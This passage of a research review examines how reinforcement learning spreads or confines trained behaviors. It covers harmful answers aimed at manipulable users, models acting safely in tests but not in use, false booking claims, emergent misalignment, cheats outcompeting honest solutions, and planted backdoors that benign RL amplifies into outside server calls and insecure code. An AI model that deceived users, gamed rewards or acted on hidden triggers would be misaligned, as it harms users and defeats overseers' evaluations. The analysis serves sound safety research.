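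Arbitrary cues also worked. In follow-up runs, half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than it had with the gullibility traits. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful, so it tries harmful answers less often. When they removed the profiles, the model learned quickly if the users' opening messages were obviously different. If the differences were subtle, the model had trouble using them after one message but found it easier after the user had replied. If the opening messages were identical, the reply was the only cue. In the runs with subtle or no differences, 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users turned harmful.

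Those last results might look different if only 2% of users were gameable. Suppose a harmful answer gains as much reward with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. Giving it then raises expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half the users are gameable, any cue that is even slightly more common among them is enough for the model to gain by giving harmful answers only when it sees the cue. When 2% are gameable, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. A profile trait can easily be that informative, but a slight difference in phrasing probably can't.

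Adding standard safety data, even until it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so those scores overstated how much its behavior had improved.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried vetoes based on a generic harm prompt, a written constitution, and a five-point harm scale with a cutoff, as well as a version that used vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, the veto stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In therapy talk and political questions, the veto caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but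 the model still became harmful by training on borderline ones that passed, probably because users' ratings still favored the more harmful of the remaining conversations.

Across the study, harmful behavior did spread between topics within a setting, and often from one setting to another. The reward explains the difference, because users who wanted honest advice penalized the behavior, but no topic brought a penalty.

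IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes another conditional outcome, from a study that IBM presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. The researchers used RL to train models on harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models came to rely on the writing style instead of the condition the developer had in mind, which was whether the request was harmful. As a result, they could behave safely in a test and unsafely in ordinary use. The models found the exploit by chance, earned a reward for it and then used it more and more. The article gives no rates, so it can't show how rare or subtle a style could be and still work as a trigger.

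### The goblin habit

A reward that OpenAI used to train one ChatGPT personality had the opposite result. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional system prompt that asked for playful language.

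Responses in the Nerdy style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response in that style as elsewhere. To find the cause, OpenAI compared RL training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

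When OpenAI tracked goblin mentions over the course of training, the rate without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it, although the reward applied only with the prompt. This suggests that the behavior spread, even though the figures above suggest that it mostly stayed in its context. When a behavior is rare, adding a fixed amount to its logit multiplies its probability by the same factor whatever the starting rate. Equal proportional growth is therefore what one would expect if training had made goblins more likely in general, largely regardless of the prompt. The parallel growth is better evidence of what training changed than the 66.7%, which reflects how often the model used the word in each context and so includes any difference the playful prompt made by itself.

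OpenAI also describes a loop that could spread the habit further. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the word became more common in rollouts. Some of those rollouts then became supervised training data, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

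OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking used these words less after the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with Nerdy. OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt of Codex, its coding product, to suppress the habit.

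OpenAI concludes that the behavior transferred from the Nerdy training. It reports no comparison run that differed only in the Nerdy reward, so its evidence doesn't distinguish direct transfer during RL from the effect of reused data. Either way, limiting a reward to one context doesn't keep the learned behavior within that context.

### What ordinary prompts contribute

The most important difference between the two cases is probably whether the behavior lowered the model's reward outside the rewarded context. In the user-feedback study, most users gave harmful encouragement low ratings, so the model could maximize its reward only by telling users apart. The Nerdy reward neither rewarded nor penalized goblins in ordinary conversations. Unless some other reward penalized them there, the model would not have earned more reward by limiting them to the rewarded context.

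A small linear model shows how this works. Suppose training changes the logit of a behavior by $w$ on ordinary prompts and by $w + g\,u$ on triggered ones. Here $w$ is a general weight, $u$ is a weight that acts only when the trigger is present, and $g$ is how strongly the model's representations register the trigger. Both weights start at zero. If only triggered prompts supply a gradient, plain gradient descent moves $u$ by $g$ times as much as $w$, so $u = g\,w$. The logit then rises by $w(1+g^2)$ on triggered prompts and by $w$ on ordinary ones:

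$$\frac{\text{rise on ordinary prompts}}{\text{rise on triggered prompts}} = \frac{1}{1+g^2}$$

The share of the rise that leaks is 50% with $g = 1$, 10% with $g = 3$, and 90% with $g = 1/3$. Some leakage is the default, and it is worst when the model represents the trigger only weakly. In this simplified picture, the goblin case resembles a very small $g$, because the training gains were nearly equal with and without the Nerdy prompt. The model could surely recognize that prompt, so the relevant $g$ is how easily training can link the trigger to this particular behavior.

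A penalty on ordinary prompts acts on $w$ alone. It can push $w$ back to zero while $u$ grows to compensate on triggered prompts. With enough training, the model learns to produce the behavior only on triggered prompts, as long as $g$ isn't zero.

In RL, that penalty has no effect until the behavior leaks into ordinary rollouts, so it is better at limiting leakage than preventing it.

### How easily the model can detect the condition

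The best controlled evidence on detection is old and comes from very small models. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue movie reviews. The reward favored positive text if a target feature was present in the prompt and negative text if it was absent. A second, spurious feature usually appeared alongside the target, so the model could base its output on either one.

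They measured *extractability*, or how easily a classifier can read a feature from the model's representations, by its minimum description length (MDL) in bits. A lower MDL means the feature is easier to extract. They divided the spurious feature's MDL by the target's, so a higher ratio means the target is easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. They also varied the share of training prompts that contained the spurious feature without the target. These counterexamples are evidence that the spurious feature does not determine the reward.

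| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt starts with a dash | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Prompt starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Prompt starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |

The last column is the share of counterexamples needed for high reward on prompts that had only the spurious feature. In a training set of 24,576 prompts, 1% is about 250 counterexamples and 5% is about 1,200. A target feature that is only moderately harder to read than the spurious one can therefore need hundreds of counterexamples.

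At the 50% share, the target was present in only a quarter of the training prompts, and the model did badly on them. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text every time. This is correct for prompts with only the spurious feature, so the high reward on those prompts doesn't mean that the model had learned to count spaces. A third possible outcome for rare triggers, then, is that the model treats triggered prompts like all the others and loses a little reward.

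The models also learned less from counterexamples than one might hope. The training data never included the target without the spurious feature, and most models with hard-to-read targets failed when tested on such prompts. They may have memorized a response to each combination they had seen. Cruz and colleagues studied one pair of features at a time and dropped runs that hadn't learned the basic task, so their percentages are unlikely to carry over to a large model. The ordering is more believable, and it fits Williams and colleagues' finding that an arbitrary but explicit color was easy to learn while a subtle difference in tone was not.

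A trigger also competes with what the model has already learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the salience of features and the values an agent learned earlier both shape how its goals generalize. Its account resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts *overshadowing*, where an animal learns mostly about the more noticeable of two cues, and *blocking*, where an animal that already relies on one cue learns little about a second cue that arrives with it. If a model already uses playful language whenever a user is casual, a new reward for playfulness under a particular system prompt might mostly strengthen its response to casual users. The paper notes that much longer training might weaken these effects.

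### Why a general rule can cost less than a gated one

Supervised fine-tuning has produced the most dramatic examples of spread. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. A model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally would seem to satisfy the training objective just as well.

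In experiments with bad medical advice, plain fine-tuning produced a generally misaligned model. To get a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, researchers had to add a KL penalty that discouraged changes to its other answers. The generally misaligned model fit the medical training data better than the narrow one and gave more bad advice on medical questions that neither had seen.

One proposed explanation is that a gate is never perfect. A question about back pain from an office chair might be about medicine or furniture, so a gated model has to hedge, while a general one doesn't. Supervised training penalizes this heavily. Suppose the general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on every medical question. The gated model does the same on 99% of them but fails to recognize the other 1% as medical, and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001 there. Its average log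 loss is 65% higher, at 0.173 instead of 0.105.

The same misses have very little effect in RL. If the bad answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, they reduce the average reward from 0.900 to 0.891. Imperfect gates are therefore a weaker reason to expect leakage from RL than from supervised fine-tuning. The explanation is uncertain even for supervised fine-tuning, because models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and the extra penalty used to train the narrow model could also explain why it fit the medical data less well.

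A second explanation applies to both kinds of training. In pretraining text, a character who gives reckless medical advice is often reckless about other things. A model may therefore already represent a broad disposition that includes the bad advice, and strengthening that disposition could take a smaller change than building a new link between medical questions and bad answers. In the linear model above, the broad disposition corresponds to $w$, and the new link is $u$ with a small $g$.

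Some supervised results are consistent with this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules to find a better-behaved solution to one narrow task. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict how well a fine-tuned model would behave on particular questions from the activations those questions produced before fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further across domains when it started from a task the model had already learned well. Behavior may therefore be more likely to leak from a context the model handles confidently than from one it barely understands.

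Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase it almost immediately, but most of that recovery depended on differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that changing the judge or cutoff substantially shifts the measured rates for the same outputs, and it treats why misalignment generalizes so broadly as an open question.

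Spread also occurs in RL, and it isn't always harmful. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used GRPO to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. After 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in domains that training hadn't covered and did better on alignment benchmarks. Two other models improved much less with the same approach. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was too weak for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward will spread as far in one model as it did in another.

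### Why preference learning keeps correlated features

Preference data is another source of leakage, because judges' choices correlate with many things besides quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models exploit. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyzes why training doesn't discard such features.

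They use a log-linear policy, which scores a response by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response. Its average is $\mu$, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. As long as the differences in score stay small, DPO settles where

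$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights. A spurious feature generally ends up with some weight if it is more common in preferred responses or if it correlates with real quality. At the start of training, the weights move in the direction of $\mu$, so a feature that is more common in preferred responses gains weight from the first step.

One exception is that the equation gives a spurious feature zero weight if its lead in preferred responses is exactly what its correlation with quality predicts. This can happen when judges respond only to quality and the model can measure quality perfectly. Judges have biases and models measure quality imperfectly, so the exception is unlikely in practice, but it means that correlation alone doesn't guarantee a lasting effect.

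More data of the same kind does not help, because it only gives a better estimate of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. In a test with a small neural network, accuracy with the spurious correlations reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The learned weight does no harm until the correlation changes, so a test on held-out training data won't reveal the problem.

The equation also gives a prediction for rare contexts. Take one feature, such as a goblin metaphor, that judges favor only on triggered prompts, and a model with no separate weight for the trigger. Let $m$ be the feature's average lead in triggered pairs, and let $v_1$ and $v_0$ be its average squared difference in triggered and ordinary pairs. The feature's weight is then

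$$\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{p\,m}{p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_0}$$

If ordinary pairs never differ in the feature, $v_0$ is zero and $p$ cancels, so the feature ends up with the same weight as if every prompt had contained the trigger. If ordinary pairs differ in the feature as much as triggered ones do, the weight is $p$ times as large, or a thousandth at $p$ = 0.1%. Leakage thus depends heavily on whether the ordinary data contains pairs in which only one response shows the behavior and judges like both responses equally well.

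*Tie training* supplies such data on purpose. Developers collect pairs of equally good responses that differ in other ways, label one of each pair the winner at random, and add the pairs to the ordinary preference data. The loss function doesn't change. A random label is as likely to favor the spurious feature as to oppose it, but if the model already relies on the feature, a label against it produces the larger correction. Over many ties, the weight shrinks toward zero. Moya and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, the remaining fraction of the weight is at most

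$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the data that isn't ties, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the spurious features vary in the ordinary pairs and in the ties. If the ties vary five times as much, making 10% of the data ties leaves at most 64% of the weight, and 25% leaves at most 38%.

They also fine-tuned a small Llama model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was really better, while details such as lobby size and the age of the building merely correlated with the right answer. These are the model's accuracies:

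| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Preferences and ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The hotel data is synthetic and its correlation was nearly perfect, so the size of the benefit on real preferences is unknown. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), reports that choosing the most useful ties gives comparable reductions with fewer ties. The method also depends on someone being able to recognize a tie. As noted in a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, ties can't take a model beyond the best available measure of quality. If even careful judges favor confident answers, their "ties" will contain the same bias.

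To keep a behavior in its context, the developer should take the ties from ordinary prompts. In the goblin case, each tie would pair two equally good answers given without the Nerdy prompt, only one of which uses a creature metaphor. Ties under the Nerdy prompt would also weaken the behavior where the developer wanted it. Nobody has yet reported this experiment for a rare trigger.

### Questions to ask of a new reward signal

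*How does the reward treat the behavior outside its intended context?* One way to check is the method from OpenAI's audit, which splits rollouts for the same prompt into those that show the behavior and those that don't, then compares their average rewards. The comparison needs to cover ordinary prompts as well as triggered ones. If the behavior lowers the reward on ordinary prompts, the model is more likely to learn a conditional policy. If it makes no difference there, the behavior will probably leak, and if it raises the reward, the incentive was never limited to the intended context.

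If the behavior appears in none of several thousand ordinary rollouts, the comparison is impossible. The developer can instead write responses that show the behavior and score those, or add them to the preference data as rejected answers or ties.

Triggered prompts may also be longer, more formal or mostly from one source, and the model may learn whichever difference is easiest to detect. Rewriting triggered prompts in an ordinary style while keeping the trigger, and ordinary prompts in the style of triggered ones, shows which cue the model follows. If the trigger and the style always appear together in the training data, the reward can't determine which one the model will use.

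A rewarded behavior may spread if a broader habit would earn the same reward. For example, rewarding a model for encouraging one kind of user can strengthen flattery in general, and rewarding a playful persona can strengthen playful language in general. The behavior is more likely to stay in its context when the broader habit would lose reward on common prompts. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest checking for spread first on the ordinary questions whose activations most resemble those of the training prompts.

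A behavior that stays in its context during RL can still spread if rollouts that show it become supervised training data for a later model, especially if the pipeline drops the system prompt that marked the context. Filtering is easiest before that reuse, while each rollout is still linked to its prompt and reward.

Finally, comparing the proportional growth of $q$ and $q_0$ across several checkpoints can reveal spread that is easy to miss in absolute terms. If $q$ rises from 2% to 20% and $q_0$ from 0.01% to 0.1%, the rate on ordinary prompts has risen by only 0.09 percentage points, but both rates have grown tenfold. The results also depend on the test prompts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trains goblin talk and reward hacking under one system prompt, then tests them under others, including a playful mentor, a string of random tokens and no system prompt at all. A behavior that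 appears even with random tokens has become part of the model's general habits.

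## When RL strengthens a faint behavior left by earlier training

RL can reinforce only behaviors that the model samples, and every model enters RL with some that it almost never shows. Most stay rare, but one that earns more reward than the alternatives can grow until the model shows it on nearly every prompt, even if the RL data contains no examples of it. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, measured this growth from a starting rate of almost zero.

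### A planted habit that paid

Lai and colleagues worked with Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In a small share of the SFT examples, the assistant sent the user's question to an outside server and used the reply. After SFT, the models did this in 0–0.2% of responses. The researchers then ran GRPO on ordinary math problems, database queries and multiple-choice exam questions, with a reward for correct answers. They did not tamper with the RL data, the reward or the training code. But the server always returned the right answer, so responses that called it usually earned higher rewards than the model's own attempts.

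On Qwen3-8B, the recorded rate of server calls on training prompts stayed at 0% for the first 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. On questions from two datasets outside the training set, the rate reached about 20% by step 600. Haiku began climbing sooner, at about step 40, and ended at about 98% on training prompts and 13% on the held-out questions. When Lai and colleagues repeated the Haiku experiment with three random seeds, the behavior rose sharply in every run, but at different points, and it reached only 40–65% on training prompts.

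In another Qwen run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the rate of server calls rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the apparent improvement in reasoning probably came from the server calls.

### How much training came before takeoff

Multiplying the listed batch sizes by the number of steps gives a rough count of the rollouts before the behavior began to spread:

| Run | Rollouts per step | Steps before takeoff | Rollouts before takeoff |
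|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no trigger | 64 | 144 | 9,216 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no trigger | 512 | 40 | 20,480 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with trigger | 16 | 50 | 800 |

The first two counts are uncertain. The Qwen batch size comes from settings for a 240-step run, but the run without a trigger lasted 600 steps. For Haiku, Lai and colleagues describe a sample of 409 responses as 1% of the run's rollouts, which implies about 40,900 rollouts, but 313 steps of 512 rollouts each would produce about 160,000.

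The 144 steps at 0% also need explaining. If the model called the server 0.2% of the time, 9,216 rollouts should have included about 18 calls. With no calls at all, RL would have had nothing to reinforce. Lai and colleagues found that calls had a higher average advantage than other responses from about step 80, so some calls must have occurred by then.

The most likely explanation is that they recorded the rate only occasionally. Their table for the other Qwen run lists it every 16 steps, in multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each value came from a single batch of 64 rollouts. If a behavior occurs in 0.2% of rollouts, nine such batches would contain no example of it about a third of the time. A developer who logs rollouts this sparsely could miss the whole early phase.

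The softmax rule described earlier explains why the curve stays flat for so long. A response's probability counts twice, once in the update to its logit and again in how far that update moves the probability. While $q$ is small, it therefore grows roughly as

$$\frac{dq}{dt} \approx c\,q^2, \qquad q(t) = \frac{q_0}{1 - c\,q_0\,t}$$

where $q_0$ here is the rate at the start of RL and $c$ depends on the learning rate and the reward advantage. The formula predicts takeoff at about $t = 1/(c\,q_0)$. Halfway there, the rate has only doubled, and 90% of the way there it has grown tenfold. A behavior that starts at 0.2% would thus be at 0.4% halfway through the wait and 2% near the end of it.

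The number of steps before a behavior starts rising quickly is also inversely proportional to its starting rate, in line with Razin and colleagues' lower bound. If a behavior that starts at 0.2% takes 150 steps to reach that point, one that starts at 0.02% would take about 1,500, which is longer than many RL runs.

### A minimum starting rate

Lai and colleagues found such a limit. RL did not amplify the behavior when they ran the same 600-step procedure on a Qwen checkpoint with a lower share of planted examples. They report that share as 2% but also say that planted examples made up less than 1% of the SFT data, so it is unclear how much weaker this seed was. The result also comes from a single run, and chance matters a great deal near the threshold.

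The best evidence on the role of chance comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar tool usually works, but after it has failed a few times, switching to another is better. They controlled how often the models tried a timely switch before RL by varying how often the training games showed one.

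Near the threshold, RL taught the switch on almost all of the puzzles' nine rules or almost none of them. Each rule had its own obstacle and tools. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. Below the threshold, RL reduced the switch's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the familiar tool.

A run's chance of taking off could be predicted before RL from the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout makes the switch and wins. A run had a one-in-ten chance when this number was about 10, an even chance at 35 and a nine-in-ten chance at 80. The number of winning rollouts was a worse predictor, because a second winner in the same group adds little. With the same total number of rollouts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of four but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

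A run may therefore fail just because it is too short. At one starting rate, none of the standard runs succeeded, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times the training budget. Training on the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10.

In Lai and colleagues' 600-step Qwen run, a starting rate of 0.2% would give about 77 groups with a server call, and a rate of 0.02% would give about eight. Based on the puzzle-world threshold of 35 groups, the behavior would probably grow at the higher rate and probably not at the lower one. The match may be a coincidence, since the threshold comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and shifted when the learning rate or optimizer changed. Such a count is still a better guide than the starting rate alone.

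It also shows how a rare context affects the chance of takeoff. In the earlier example, with $p$ = 0.1% and $q$ = 1%, a 1,000-step run produced about 19 informative groups. If successes in other contexts contributed nothing, the chance of takeoff would be somewhere between 10% and 50%.

RL can make a behavior much more likely in a rare context by rewarding it in common ones. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the switch on one rule during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from the other rules.

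Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, separated the effect of earlier exposure in pretraining from the effect of frequency during RL. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic problems set in one story context, plus a varying share of very simple problems set in a second. When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the skill did not transfer to it during RL, even though half the RL problems used that context. At 1%, the skill transferred even to the hardest problems in the second context. This 1% is a share of pretraining data, so it isn't comparable to a behavior rate of 1%.

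Chance also affects larger models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL on early checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model sometimes failed to improve its math, depending on the random seed.

### What the reward has to favor

The behavior also has to increase the reward. Lai and colleagues argue that RL would not amplify a habit unrelated to the reward and would suppress one that lowered it. The server calls met this condition because the server had the answer to every training question.

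The KL penalty was too weak to stop them. The Qwen settings list a coefficient of $\beta$ = 0.04. On a question the model can't answer by itself, always calling the server gains a full point of reward. Going from calling 0.2% of the time to calling every time adds $\ln(1/0.002)$, or about 6.2 nats, of KL divergence, for a penalty of only 0.25.

A second experiment by Lai and colleagues complicates the claim about unrelated habits. They had the server attach extra text to its correct answers. The text itself was not rewarded, but the model copied it into responses that were, and RL reinforced the whole response. When the extra text was insecure code, Qwen's rate of insecure code on held-out programming prompts rose from 6% to 72%, counting only responses that did not call the server. A control model without the planted habit stayed at 2%. With fewer planted examples, the rate ended at 26%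 or 52%.

A behavior that earns no reward can become more common if it regularly accompanies one that does, and it can then appear on its own. The effect was smaller on Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, where rates rose from 8–12% to 18–22%. Haiku readily learned to call the server but refused to copy the extra text when it was a product recommendation.

### The triggered version

Lai and colleagues also made the planted habit depend on a trigger, a stock instruction that often accompanies multiple-choice questions. On held-out questions with the trigger, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from about 1% to about 30% by step 220, but it stayed at zero without the trigger. Haiku's rate with the trigger stayed near its starting value for about 50 steps, then reached about 73% by step 100, while its rate without the trigger stayed at about 7%. The 73% probably refers to training prompts, since the paper's overall range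 for held-out prompts is 13–30%.

The zero for Qwen is weaker evidence than it seems that the model learned to make calls only when the trigger is present. Going from 1% to 30% multiplies the odds of the behavior by about 42. If training had raised the logit equally on all prompts, a rate of 0.001% without the trigger would have risen to only 0.04%, which a test of 500 prompts would usually miss. The reward didn't discourage calls on ordinary prompts either, because the server was just as accurate there. The behavior most likely stayed in its context because the model almost never tried it elsewhere. With longer training, the model might have started making calls on ordinary prompts too.

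Haiku's steady 7% is harder to explain. At that rate, about a quarter of all groups of four would contain a call, which should have been plenty to learn from. Haiku may have already solved most of the untriggered training questions, many of them grade-school math, so making a call would not have increased its reward.

The trigger instruction was common during RL. The standard pool had five datasets of equal size, three of them multiple-choice. If the instruction appeared throughout two or three of the multiple-choice datasets, $p$ was 40–60%. At four prompts per step, Haiku would then have trained on 80–120 triggered prompts in its first 50 steps. At $p$ = 0.1%, reaching that number would take 20,000–30,000 steps.

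Lai and colleagues compared different trigger phrases, varied the number of planted examples and tracked the advantages during training. But they never varied how often the trigger appeared in the RL data, and they report no value for $p$. They note that a trigger has to be common enough in that data for RL to reinforce the behavior. The experiment therefore shows that RL can amplify a conditional behavior in a common context, but not how rare the context can be.

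Haiku's early takeoff may have been luck, or the starting rate may have been higher on the training prompts than on the held-out test. Even at $p$ = 60%, 50 steps produced only about 480 triggered rollouts, and a behavior with a 0.2% starting rate would appear in about one of them. A higher rate on the training prompts is plausible because the RL data included the same datasets as the SFT data, while the test questions came from elsewhere.

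Some triggers did not confine the behavior well even before RL. Lai and colleagues compared nine trigger phrases in Qwen models whose planted habit was much stronger. With the phrases that confined it best, the models called the server 94–95% of the time when the trigger was present and 0–18% when it was absent. With two medical phrases, the rate without the trigger was 28–29%, close to the 32% of a model trained to call the server on every prompt. These rates come from SFT alone, so they don't show whether RL would make calls without the trigger more or less common.

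The triggered habit also took far fewer planted examples to establish. On Qwen, the attack's success rose sharply at 40–45 examples, compared with about 3,000 for the general version, which has no trigger. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has a strong tendency to answer directly, which the general version has to overcome on every prompt and the triggered version on only a few.

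### Why an early lead grows

Server calls had a clear reward advantage. But often a model has two ways to earn the same reward, and the reward can't determine which one it learns. The research group Geodesic studied this case in a softmax policy with three actions, two that earn the same high reward and one that earns less.

Suppose actions A and B both earn 1, action C earns 0, and the model starts with probabilities of 2%, 1% and 97%. The average reward is 0.03, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.97. Multiplying it by each action's probability gives the relative sizes of their logit updates:

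$$\Delta z_A \propto 0.02 \times 0.97 = 0.0194, \qquad \Delta z_B \propto 0.01 \times 0.97 = 0.0097$$

A's logit rises twice as fast as B's, which makes A more likely relative to B and increases its lead again at the next step. If training follows the exact gradient until the model succeeds 99% of the time, A ends with a probability of about 97% and B with about 2%. A was twice as likely as B at the start and is 50 times as likely at the end, even though A never earned more reward than B.

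This is the *rich-get-richer* effect. Geodesic proves that, with exact gradients, if two actions are tied for best, the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing in favor of the one that started out more likely. It credits the first proof to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), which also shows RL selecting among several conditional policies in a language model.

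Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so luck can create the initial lead. If A and B both start at 1%, a batch of 64 rollouts contains one of them but not the other about half the time. Whichever appears first gets reinforced and is then more likely to appear again. A batch of 2,048 would contain each about 20 times, so neither would gain much advantage by chance. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that start from an even split end far apart with small batches and a high learning rate, and closer together with large batches and a low learning rate.

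Geodesic also simulated competition between an honest solution that works on 80% of tasks and a cheat that always works. The model learns to cheat if the two start out equally likely, but it learns the honest solution first if the cheat starts out much rarer. By then the average reward is about 0.8, so the cheat's advantage has fallen from nearly 1 to about 0.2. For the same probability, the cheat now grows about a fifth as fast as before, but with enough training it still takes over. A model that looks honest partway through RL may therefore become less honest if the run continues.

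Geodesic warns that its models don't prove language models behave this way. A language model can give far more than three responses, and training on one prompt changes its answers to others. The slow start and sudden rise in Lai and colleagues' runs fit the mechanism, but the behavior also earned more reward in those runs.

### Patterns left by pretraining

RL can strengthen a faint behavior even when no one planted examples of it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on math data that included worked solutions in up to three recognizable formats: two kinds of Python code and one in ordinary prose. They then trained the models with RL, mostly PPO, on grade-school math problems and rewarded only correct answers. Within about one pass through the problems, the models usually settled on a single format and almost stopped using the others.

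The format that was most common at the start didn't always remain so. In one 150-million-parameter model, a format that started at 28% of answers displaced one that started at 62%. The format that took over was more accurate, so a higher advantage could have made up for its lower initial probability.

But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of pretraining data in the losing format, RL converged on that format instead, and overall accuracy fell. The model had begun RL using the two formats about equally often, and the first format was still more accurate. The outcome also depended on scale. With a mixture of all three formats, a one-billion-parameter model converged on prose, its least common format at the start, although one of the code formats was initially more accurate.

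The three-action model does not account for these cases, because only the starting probabilities and rewards matter in it. The amount of pretraining data seems to affect how readily RL can strengthen a format, even when it hardly changes how often the model uses that format before RL. Two checkpoints with the same measured $q$ can therefore respond differently to the same RL run.

The algorithm also makes some difference. With a KL penalty ten times stronger, PPO kept some of the prose answers at about the same accuracy, but GRPO still converged on one format. Expert iteration, which here restarted from the original model in every round, shifted the mix of formats only slightly and improved accuracy less.

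*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view of RL that fits these results, in which pretraining already gives successful responses some probability and RL turns rare successes into reliable ones. A base model often matches its RL-trained version when it gets enough attempts at each problem. The same process can make an unwanted behavior reliable.

It can even do so in a context that RL never visits. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used GRPO to train three models on about 1,000 obscure factual questions that contained no email addresses or other private data. Before and after, they asked for 200 real email addresses from the public archive of the energy company Enron, with several attempts at each:

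| Model | Addresses recalled before RL | Addresses recalled after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

Recall of invented addresses stayed at zero during training, so the models weren't just guessing more. Refusals fell by about five percentage points on the two Qwen models and not at all on DeepSeek-V3.1. Recall of real addresses probably rose because practice at retrieving obscure facts also made other memorized facts easier to retrieve. The figures compare each original model with its best RL checkpoint, so they may overstate the typical increase. They still show a behavior growing even though its context never appeared during RL and nothing rewarded it directly.

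### A clean test before RL

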